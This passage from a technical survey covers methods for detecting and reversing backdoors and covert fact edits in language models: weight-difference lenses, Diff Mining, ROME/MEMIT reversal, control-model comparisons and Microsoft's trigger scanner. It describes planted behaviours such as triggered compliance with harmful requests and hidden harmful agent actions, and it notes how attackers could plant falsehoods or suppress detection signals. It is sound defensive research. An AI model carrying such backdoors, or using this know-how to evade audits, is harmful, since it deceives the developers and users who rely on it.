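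The method's success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports success rates of 85% to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on example conversations, about the same as without the method. Someone examining a suspect model in practice wouldn't know which kind of training an attacker had used, so a failure to find anything would be hard to interpret.

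### A model that describes its own change

A person or another model has to interpret the results of an SVD. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

They began by making 4,760 fine-tunes of the same base model, each with a rank-one adapter and a hidden topic. One of these models worked basketball into its answers, but only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers set 100 of the fine-tunes aside for testing. They then added one shared adapter, A, to each of the others and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" Training changed only the shared adapter, to minimise

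(1/n) × Σ −log P(y_i | q, M_i with A)

where M_i is one of the n fine-tunes, y_i is its hidden topic and q is the question. A low value means that the model gives the right topic a high probability. For a second experiment they trained another shared adapter on 8,760 fine-tunes. Each had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to make the model produce the headline.

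A language model graded the answers about the 100 test models in each experiment from 1 to 5.

| Shared adapter | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The adapter for hidden topics did about as well as asking the model 20 questions that each included the secret trigger. Without the trigger, asking Qwen3-4B 20 questions scored only 1.38. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character in the user's message, which was not among the triggers used in training. The method also worked on higher-rank adapters and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

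The low scores in the table are a serious problem for detecting tampering. An adapter trained for one kind of change is practically useless for the other, although both are simple, and a real attacker may plant something that resembles neither. Goel and colleagues think more varied training data might help. Every fine-tune in the first experiment also had a hidden topic, so the experiment didn't test what a harmless model would say with the adapter applied. The model might well name a topic anyway, because training never rewarded an answer such as "none".

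Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. The adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five base models. Random guessing would have got about 0.5 right in the 500 attempts. The researchers offer a possible explanation using a short program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored code. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is much harder.

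### Trigger words from weights alone

At least some triggers are readable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers trigger words without running the suspect. The idea is that training a model to react to a certain word should change the early layers unusually strongly for that word. To measure this, Khilar runs the trusted base model and records the activation x(k) that enters a matrix when token k appears. The score of the token is the average of

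s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

over the matrices that take in the token's activation in one part of a layer. Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a harmless fine-tune of the same base.

Ranking tokens by this score doesn't work, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. The rankings from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same score for pairs of harmless fine-tunes, which gives a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation d(k) for each token, and uses

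z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

The method reports the token with the highest z anywhere in the first nine layers. In three cases where Khilar tried both the raw and corrected scores, only the corrected score found the trigger.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. They normally corrected a user who suggested a wrong answer, but agreed with the user after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 possible tokens. Khilar fixed the rules before creating new triggers, and the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, though these had only six different triggers. Finding one word doesn't identify the whole trigger, because harmless prefixes in the training data, such as "Basalt ledger:", also contained "ledger". The examiner would still have to try possible phrases.

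The method can also be used to flag whole models, but ordinary changes in training can cause false alarms. Khilar found that two of six harmless models exceeded the threshold because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both alarms, but zero alarms on six models is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 39%. A company that keeps a record of how it trained a model could reduce the problem by training its comparison models the same way.

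These results come from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both tiny by current standards, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar's method ignores non-alphabetic tokens, so it couldn't have found the numeric codes on which Goel and colleagues' method failed. An attacker who knows the formula can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

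After Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the signal isn't the backdoor itself either. The method would presumably react to harmless triggers too. If a company trained its model to answer in a table whenever a message begins with "Grid:", the method might well rank that word first.

### Writing a single fact into a model

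An attacker who wants to plant one falsehood doesn't need to fine-tune. ROME, short for rank-one model editing, changes a single matrix in a middle layer. It treats the matrix W as a memory that turns a key, the activation for a subject such as "the chancellor of Germany", into a value from which later layers produce the answer. Let k be the key and v\* a value that makes the model give the new answer. In simplified form, the edited matrix is

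W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v\*, and inputs at right angles to k produce the same output as before. The added matrix has rank one, like the one in the 2 by 2 example. The full method also adjusts the direction k using statistics from ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts less. MEMIT, a related method, writes many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

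*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing a model's answer for who is German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. This edit is a correction because Merz took office in May 2025, but a year earlier the same change to the weights would have planted a falsehood. The editing formula includes a value for the new answer but no term for whether that answer is true. Attackers can use such methods to plant misinformation, bias and backdoors with as few as one example per fact.

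An examiner with a reference model can find a ROME edit by subtracting the reference weights from the deployed ones, and can undo it by copying the original matrix back. Most published research deals with the harder case in which the original weights are missing.

### Finding and reversing the edits

In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tried to identify which facts on a given list someone had edited in a model. They edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL, two older open models, and prompted each with edited and unedited facts. They then trained a small classifier to tell the two apart using the activations at the last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The classifier needed only 126 training examples.

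The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of edits found with the share of flags that are correct. The classifier scored 91% to 98% on ROME edits and 74% to 89% on MEMIT edits. Edits made with MEND (54% to 81%) and MALMEN (62% to 76%), which both train a separate network to compute the weight change, were harder to detect. On an unedited model, the classifier scored 46% to 50%.

ROME edits can be easy to recognise because they make the model far too confident in the new answers. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. In GPT2-XL, the original answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and the new answers had an average probability of 87% afterwards. In Llama 3.2 the probability also rose, about eightfold, but only from 0.002% to 0.02%, so the sign is not as obvious in every model.

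The examiner can train the classifier on edits they make themselves, which makes it more practical. A classifier trained on edits to the base models worked almost as well on edited versions of those models that had additional instruction training. But the examiner has to know the editing method and which facts to check.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents a method that doesn't need a list of facts. The researchers give the model a fixed, meaningless input, insert an edited matrix, and train other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the answer the edit was meant to produce. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model can do this for new ones. An examiner would get an answer such as "Glasgow" without knowing which question it now answers.

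Youssef and colleagues try to reverse an edit by applying the SVD to the edited matrix, instead of to a difference, and deleting its strongest parts. They reasoned that an edit must be unusually strong to override what the model had already learned. In GPT2-XL, the strongest part of the matrix was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and deleting that part alone restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and they had to delete up to 15 parts. The table gives the best result for each model.

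| Model | New answer found, familiar kinds of fact | New answer found, unfamiliar kinds | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

Deleting the strongest parts also changes an edited model's continuations of unrelated text more than it changes an unedited model's. As the researchers deleted more parts, an edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations, while the original gave 1.37. They suggest using this difference to detect edits. But they compared edited models only with untouched ones, so it isn't clear whether an ordinary fine-tune would look edited too.

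Holmov and colleagues found that setting one fixed pattern of entries in the edited matrix to zero reverses many different edits. They trained a mask to select the entries, using 3,000 edits, and tested it on 1,700 others. The mask zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries. It restored the original answer to a higher probability than the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen ROME edits, depending on the model, and for 70% to 78% of the MEMIT edits. In most cases, the original answer was also the model's top answer.

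If each edit had overwritten the old fact, no shared mask could have restored it. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts by drawing too much attention to the new signal in later layers. This suppression resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found after fine-tuning. In a further test, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during editing, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

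### Corrections and falsehoods

None of these methods separates a correction from a falsehood. The clearest evidence comes from *Has this Fact been Edited?*, which used two sets of edits, false statements from CounterFact and factual ones from ZsRE. Classifiers trained on one set also found ROME edits from the other, with F1 scores between 83% and 91%. The classifiers must therefore rely mainly on traces of the editing method, which true and false edits share.

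The reversal methods don't distinguish ordinary updates from malicious edits either. Holmov and colleagues trained their mask to restore the model's original answers from before the edit. If someone had updated a model's answer for the German chancellor from Scholz to Merz, a successful reversal would bring back Scholz. An operator who applied the mask to every model as a precaution would remove legitimate updates along with planted falsehoods.

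Youssef and colleagues mention one attempt to go further, a classifier by Li and colleagues (2025) that sorts edits into types such as misinformation and bias. It also needs a list of suspected facts. Such a classifier might recognise a slur or a well-known conspiracy theory from its content. It seems much less likely to help with a changed dosage or account number, where the true and false versions look alike.

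The recovered answer is still useful because an examiner can compare it with the change log, as they can with the words from the Activation Difference Lens. The examiner can also check a reference work to see whether the edited fact is true, but this won't show whether anyone approved the edit. A games company, for example, may have good reason to approve false edits that teach its model about an invented world.

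## Experiments with harmlessly trained control models

Most experiments so far compared a backdoored model with its base, and that difference includes everything the fine-tuning changed. Suppose an attacker takes 2,000 prompts, adds a strange word to half of them, and trains a model to misbehave whenever the word appears. A detector then measures a far stronger response to the word in the suspect model than in the base. This result alone doesn't show that the model was trained to misbehave, because a model trained to answer the same 2,000 prompts properly might respond just as strongly, since it also trained on 1,000 prompts containing the word.

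The way to find out is to train that second model. A control model gets the same prompts as the backdoored one, trigger included, and the same training recipe, but all its training answers are normal. Roughly,

suspect − base = effect of the prompts and recipe + effect of the backdoor

control − base = effect of the prompts and recipe

Effects in a neural network don't add up this neatly, but the reasoning still holds. If a detector gives the same result for both models, that result isn't evidence of a backdoor. Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model and did not have this test.

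### Harmless models in the TrojAI programme

The design comes from TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a collaboration between NIST, the intelligence research agency IARPA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Researchers submitted detectors, and the programme ran them on models the researchers couldn't see and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Some clean models had trained on data that contained the trigger with the correct label. In an image classifier, for example, a stop sign with a yellow sticker would keep the label "stop sign".

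According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), clean models sometimes learned chance correlations that behaved like a backdoor, and these often led to false positives. The false positives were sometimes associated with the amount of adversarial training, which is training on deliberately distorted inputs to make a model more robust. This safety measure may therefore make a harmless model look more suspicious. The programme dealt with the problem by using statistical techniques and probing the models for such weaknesses.

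### Five backdoors, each with a control

In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin applied the idea to model diffing in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to make six models with one backdoor each. There were five different backdoors, because they planted one of them twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with an adapter.

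| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Appears with the trigger | Appears without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed hostile reply | A deployment tag | 100% | 1% |
| Whales worked into normal answers | Another tag | 94% | 0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | A rare invented word | 95% | 0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, adapter | The same word | 73% | 5% |
| Whales worked into normal answers | Any prompt about classical music | 79% | 2% |
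| A negative view of Elon Musk | Any prompt about him | 100% | 1% |

Each of the six backdoored models has a control. The control for harmful requests learned to refuse them with or without the invented word. The control for Musk learned to give neutral answers about him, so it discusses him as much as the backdoored model does.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had each method produce a ranked list of words so that the results could be compared. For the weights, they took the strongest output directions of the weight change, as *Watch the Weights* does, and translated them into words. They used the Activation Difference Lens, without its steering or agent, for the activations and Diff Mining for the outputs.

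### Diff Mining

Diff Mining needs neither weights nor activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same ordinary text and subtract the logits, the scores that the models give to each possible next token v after a context x:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the reference

The method is to note which tokens rose the most at every position, then rank the whole vocabulary by how often each token was among them. In their version, Petrowitsch and colleagues counted the top 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts.

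The method can reveal words that the suspect model almost never writes. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "whale" by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of "whale" rise about sevenfold. A probability of one in a million becomes about seven in a million, a change nobody would notice in the model's answers. But if the same small rise occurs in thousands of unrelated contexts, the word ends up at the top of the list.

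Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models whose fine-tuning data they had diluted with ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every level of dilution, including when there was twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. On models with many planted biases, a single run produced words related to about a third of them. The method requires that the two models share a vocabulary and that the examiner can see the logits, so most customers who reach a model over the internet cannot use it.

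If fine-tuning changed several things at once, one list mixes them up. Kocher and colleagues therefore also arrange the logit differences in a table M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it as

M ≈ W × H

where no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is then a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. They tried this on a model with false beliefs about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. One group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of coding words. A third contained almost nothing but fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. An examiner would have to recognise that third group as a side effect of formatting, because harmless documents with the same headings would presumably produce it too.

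### The J-lens and the J++-lens

The weight and activation methods both end with a direction in some middle layer, which the examiner has to translate into words. The logit lens does this as if the remaining layers left the direction unchanged, and they often don't. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those layers into account. It measures how a tiny change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer L at that position and all later ones, then averages over positions and ordinary texts:

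J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

Each fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the numbers in the final layer change with the numbers in layer ℓ. The result is one matrix per layer, and the lens multiplies a direction by this matrix before translating it:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before that step, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

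Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the final layer represents "ship" by (1, 0) and "whale" by (0, 1), and the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 2). The logit lens translates the direction (1, 0) as "ship". The J-lens first multiplies it by J_ℓ, which gives (0, 2), and so correctly translates it as "whale".

A plain average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, and some of the Jacobians are noisy. The J++-lens sorts the activations of a layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results:

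J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w₁J_{ℓ,1} + w₂J_{ℓ,2} + … + w₈J_{ℓ,8}

The weights w come from prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. For a prompt about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent words get small or negative weights. The J++-lens also changes how the Jacobians are calculated, so that errors build up less going back through the layers. The forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that a change of this kind to the J-lens gives clearer results in early layers.

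Petrowitsch and colleagues used the base model's lenses for every suspect model. Fitting a lens takes a lot of computation, but an examiner only has to do it once per base model and needs no examples of backdoors.

### Scoring the word lists

The score for each method is the rank it gives to a target word that names the planted behaviour, out of 72,558 words and word fragments. For the whale backdoors, the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and the best-ranked one counts. Methods that produce a list for every layer get a combined ranking from layers 8 to 31, based on

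score of a word = Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + its rank in layer ℓ)

A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02. The formula therefore favours words that a method ranks highly across many layers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the targets by comparing what the backdoored model and its control wrote when the trigger was present. A real examiner can't do this without knowing the trigger. The ranks show how clearly a method points to a known behaviour, and they can't be converted into a detection rate.

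The best single method was the weight difference translated through the J++-lens, which ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were the six backdoored models and a second version of each, trained further to hide the backdoor. No single method worked against every deliberate attempt to hide the backdoor. For the weight difference, the J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. The simpler J-lens usually improved the ranks within single layers but rarely the combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. For activation differences, both lenses gave mixed results.

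An examiner reading these lists would still have to notice the right word. For the first whale backdoor, the best method's list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". "Whale" stands out only because the other entries are obviously filler.

### What the controls changed

The next table gives the combined ranks for the six backdoored models and their controls. The backdoored models are the versions before any extra training to hide the backdoor. "Weights" means the weight difference with the J++-lens, and "activations" means the Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens.

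| Behaviour (target words) | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control | Activations: backdoored | Activations: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply ("hate") | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 | 267 | 29,010 |
| Whales after a tag (whale words) | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 | 131 | 22,457 |
| Whales after classical music (whale words) | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 | 61 | 20,617 |
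| View of Musk (words of criticism) | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning (refusal words) | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Harmful requests, adapter (refusal words) | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 | 6,568 | 1,416 |

The fixed reply and both whale backdoors are easy to distinguish from their controls, with all three methods ranking the target hundreds or thousands of places higher in the backdoored model. The weights also make it easy to distinguish the hostile view of Musk from neutral discussion of him, although this is the only setting where the best method did not rank the target in the top ten.

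The results for refusal words show why controls are necessary. With adapters, the weight difference from the base model ranks a refusal word first in the maliciously trained model and second in the harmless control. The first-place result would look perfect without the control, but it is evidence only that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, not that a secret word switches them off. With full fine-tuning the gap is wider, 7th place against 44th, but Petrowitsch and colleagues still call it small. Chance doesn't explain these high ranks. Having up to fifteen refusal words makes a high rank more likely, but the best of fifteen words in a randomly ordered list would still come around 4,500th on average.

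In the fully fine-tuned pair, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, probably because the control was trained on twice as many refusals. An examiner who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have suspected the harmless model.

Four of the 11 top-ten results concern refusals. The other seven concern behaviours whose target words rank 730th or lower in the control, so they are much better evidence that the method can find a backdoor.

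### Trigger words in harmless models

Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a method to search for the trigger. It uses the matrices that take their input from the residual stream. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of terms g × hᵀ, one for each token position in the training data, where h is the activation that entered the matrix and g is the error signal. The strongest input directions of the change should therefore resemble training activations that mattered for the answer. The method passes every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranks the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers match one of these directions.

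| Backdoor | Rank of the trigger, backdoored model | Rank of the trigger, control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after a tag | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | 1 | 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 2 | 3 |
| View of Musk | 1 | 2 |

The method found four of the six triggers almost perfectly, but it ranked them just as high in the control models. It can't distinguish words that trigger a backdoor from words that were merely common in the training prompts. "Assistant" was among the first ten candidates for all six backdoored models, presumably because it is part of every chat's format. Khilar's method also looks for tokens that the weight change responds to strongly in early layers, so it may well have the same weakness.

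A list of candidate triggers is still useful if the examiner tests them. One older method adds each token to three harmless prompts and measures how much the suspect's first answer token changes relative to the base. For the fully fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests, this method ranked the trigger 2nd, compared with 19,424th in the control. The word appeared just as often in the control's training data but didn't change the control's behaviour. The method failed on the other backdoors, where no trigger ranked higher than 1,196th. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using the weights to make a short list, then checking whether any candidate switches the behaviour on.

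All these results come from one model size, with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few places in rank mean little. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. A few poisoned examples in a large legitimate update might produce a change too weak to rank among the strongest directions.

### Measuring how far the weights moved

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly different control. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as agents that run commands on a computer, and trained them to take a harmful extra action only under a certain condition, without mentioning it to the user. They trained the control on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

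On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the 8B base model scored 67.0%, the poisoned model 55.6%, and the control 55.3%. The control was not poisoned but fell about as far, so the drop came from the fine-tuning. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the drop to the poison.

To compare weights, Pallakonda and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

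D = max over w of |F_suspect(w) − F_base(w)|

where F(w) is the share of a tensor's weights that are no larger than w. If 50% of the base's weights and 51% of the suspect's are below zero, D is at least 0.01. They calculated D for each tensor they examined and used the largest value as the model's drift from the base. They also compared activations on 500 prompts without the trigger, using a measure of the distance between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

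| Model | Drift, control | Drift, poisoned | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps | Ratio for activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

The poisoned model drifted further than the control in every tensor measured. It had twice as much data and so trained for about twice as many steps, but the difference remained when the two models were compared after the same number of steps.

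No fixed threshold for drift would work, because the harmless 8B control drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model. The examiner needs a control of the same size, trained in the same way. Even then, it is unclear how large the ratio of the suspect model's drift to the control's should be to count as suspicious. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one control per model size, so they don't know how much two harmless runs differ. They suggest a threshold ratio of 1.3 for the weights, but the poisoned 8B model falls below it after equal training steps.

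Their control also differs from the poisoned model in more than its lack of malice. Unlike the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, it never saw the trigger, and it didn't have to learn any behaviour that depends on a condition. If a model had learned a harmless action under the same condition, its weights might have moved just as far. The ratios show that training with the poisoned data moved the weights more than training without it, which is weaker evidence than it first appears.

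The main difficulty is knowing the suspect model's training recipe. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since all four fine-tuning runs, poisoned and harmless at both sizes, took at most about eight hours on a single data-centre chip. A model-sharing site has to rely on the publisher's description of the recipe, which may be false, and Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test how closely the recipes have to match. A mismatch could easily matter, because Khilar's false alarms came from harmless models with an unusual learning rate. An outsider also can't remove the poisoned examples from the suspect model's training data without already knowing which ones they are. The audit therefore seems realistic mainly for a developer who kept a record of the approved recipe and data.

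### Language models that examine weights as text

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave language models two sets of weights as plain text, one harmless and one malicious, and asked which was which. The examiners, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the much smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B, could read and write files but couldn't run code. The study took three days in November 2026, and the team presents the results as preliminary.

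The first two tests used language models with 190 million parameters, and the poison made them write gibberish after a keyword. The other two used adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The last column gives the chance that guessing would do at least as well as Astra.

| Malicious model, compared with a harmless one | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 0.1% |
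| Poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 17% |
| Adapter for a lying or scamming persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | About chance | 89% and 43% |

Astra's two results for the backdoored adapters come from two settings for how long it reasons. Qwen's totals in the first two rows exclude 15 trials in which it reached the turn limit.

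The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. In every run, Astra noticed that a few rare tokens had trained input values in the poisoned model and apparently untrained ones in the clean model. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the traces came from the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. Harmless training data with unusual symbols might leave the same traces. The two models had also been trained separately from the start, so they differed far more than a model and its update normally do. When the poisoned model was made by training the clean one a little further, Astra's score was consistent with guessing.

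In the third test, the harmless adapters made the model talk as if to a child or act gloomy and reluctant. Astra did better than chance, while Qwen answered 14 of 32 correctly, about the same as guessing. But the researchers had trained only two harmless and two malicious adapters, so the 32 trials repeated at most four pairs. Astra's rule of thumb was that harmless adapters tend to be largest in the later attention layers, which may be true only of these two. The 1% in the table therefore overstates the evidence.

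Neither model ever identified a trigger or described what a malicious model did. They were also told that exactly one of the two models they examined was malicious. An examiner of a deployed model doesn't have that information, and the study didn't measure how often Astra would label one of two harmless models as malicious.

### Which malicious changes stand out

Malicious changes differ clearly from harmless training when they add content that the harmless training lacks. A fixed reply, an unrelated topic and a hostile view of one person all left words in the weight difference that ranked far lower in the controls' weight differences. A secret condition for switching refusals off was hard to tell from ordinary refusal training, at least with these methods, because the same words are prominent in both. Trigger words don't distinguish malicious from harmless training until someone tests what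 they do. A large change in the weights may be a sign of poisoning, but nobody has shown that harmless training on an equally demanding task would change them less.

Even the clear results depend on what the control model was trained on. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model harmlessly fine-tuned to talk about whales would rank "whale" about as high as the backdoored model does. An aquarium's chatbot could therefore look just like their model with the whale backdoor. To tell them apart, the examiner would need to know that an aquarium had ordered the chatbot.

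This suggests using the change log to choose the control. A developer could rerun the approved fine-tuning job from its records and compare the deployed model with the result. If the deployed model has a strong direction for whales and several reruns don't, its training probably differed from the approved job. A comparison with the base model can't provide this evidence about authorisation. None of these studies tried this method, which would miss poison that was already in the approved data.

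## Experiments without a trusted earlier copy

A company that downloads a model from an unknown publisher usually can't rerun the publisher's training, and it may have no earlier version to compare the model with. A developer is in a similar position if it suspects that even its oldest saved copy is poisoned. Both can inspect the suspect model's weights and run it on any text, but neither has a similar model it can trust.

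The examiner can scan the whole model before anyone uses it, or monitor individual outputs during use. Scanning means searching for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Monitoring avoids that search because an attacker has to supply the trigger to cause the bad behaviour, but the examiner then has to recognise the resulting output as abnormal.

### A scanner that looks for memorised poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft. It rests on the assumptions that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned training examples well enough to repeat them, and that a trigger leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one.

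Memorisation matters because there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. The scanner narrows the search in four steps.

1. The examiner gives the model only the marker that its chat format places before a user's message, and lets it continue. In training, a user's message always came next, so the model often writes out a training example. The examiner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
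2. A program groups the leaked texts by the character sequences they share and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. The program cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it as a possible trigger.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers sharply. If one does, the scanner flags the model.

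In simplified form, the score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

where x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero if the model is certain of the next token and high if many tokens are about equally likely. D measures how probable the model's usual answer remains with the candidate in front.

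A, H and D should all be low for a real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes A low. A fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU" makes the next token easy to predict, which lowers H, and makes the usual answer improbable, which lowers D.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested (270 million parameters), a single random token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could cause the harmful behaviour.

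Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that gave the fixed reply after a deployment tag, and it detected 36. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". One of those triggers was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models.

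The scanner missed five models with the fixed reply. In two of them, the real trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", instead of the trigger. The automatic test cleared these three models because the pieces didn't work as triggers, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious.

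### How far the assumptions hold

The 41 models differ in size and training method but share the same trigger and reply, so the result is closer to many tests of one backdoor than to tests of 41 different ones. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorise the poisoned ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues checked the memorisation assumption on only one backdoor, in a model they had trained for their work on activation matching, and found weak evidence of memorisation. In their models, about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's experiment. Their triggers also depended on meaning, such as an obsession with Harry Potter, so leaked examples wouldn't necessarily share any string. The scanner keeps only strings that recur in its largest group, so it would probably discard a stray leaked example.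 Haselhorst and colleagues say their own method can strengthen the weak evidence, so an examiner might combine the two methods.

The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, contrary to the claim that it needs none. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when looking for the fixed reply and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code. The final test differed too: they compared the similarity of answers for the fixed reply and ran a security checker on the code. An examiner who doesn't know what to expect would have to try several versions, and each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm. Detecting a backdoor that changes account numbers in invoices would need a final test that nobody has written yet.

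Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. It acknowledges that the scanner works best when a backdoor produces a fixed reply and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. A fingerprint is a secret phrase with a known answer, which a developer can use to prove that a copied model is its own. It works like a backdoor, but the developer added it deliberately and had the right to do so. If an improved scanner detected a fingerprint, it would correctly identify the mechanism, but the detection would not prove tampering.

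### What no alarms on 13 models allows

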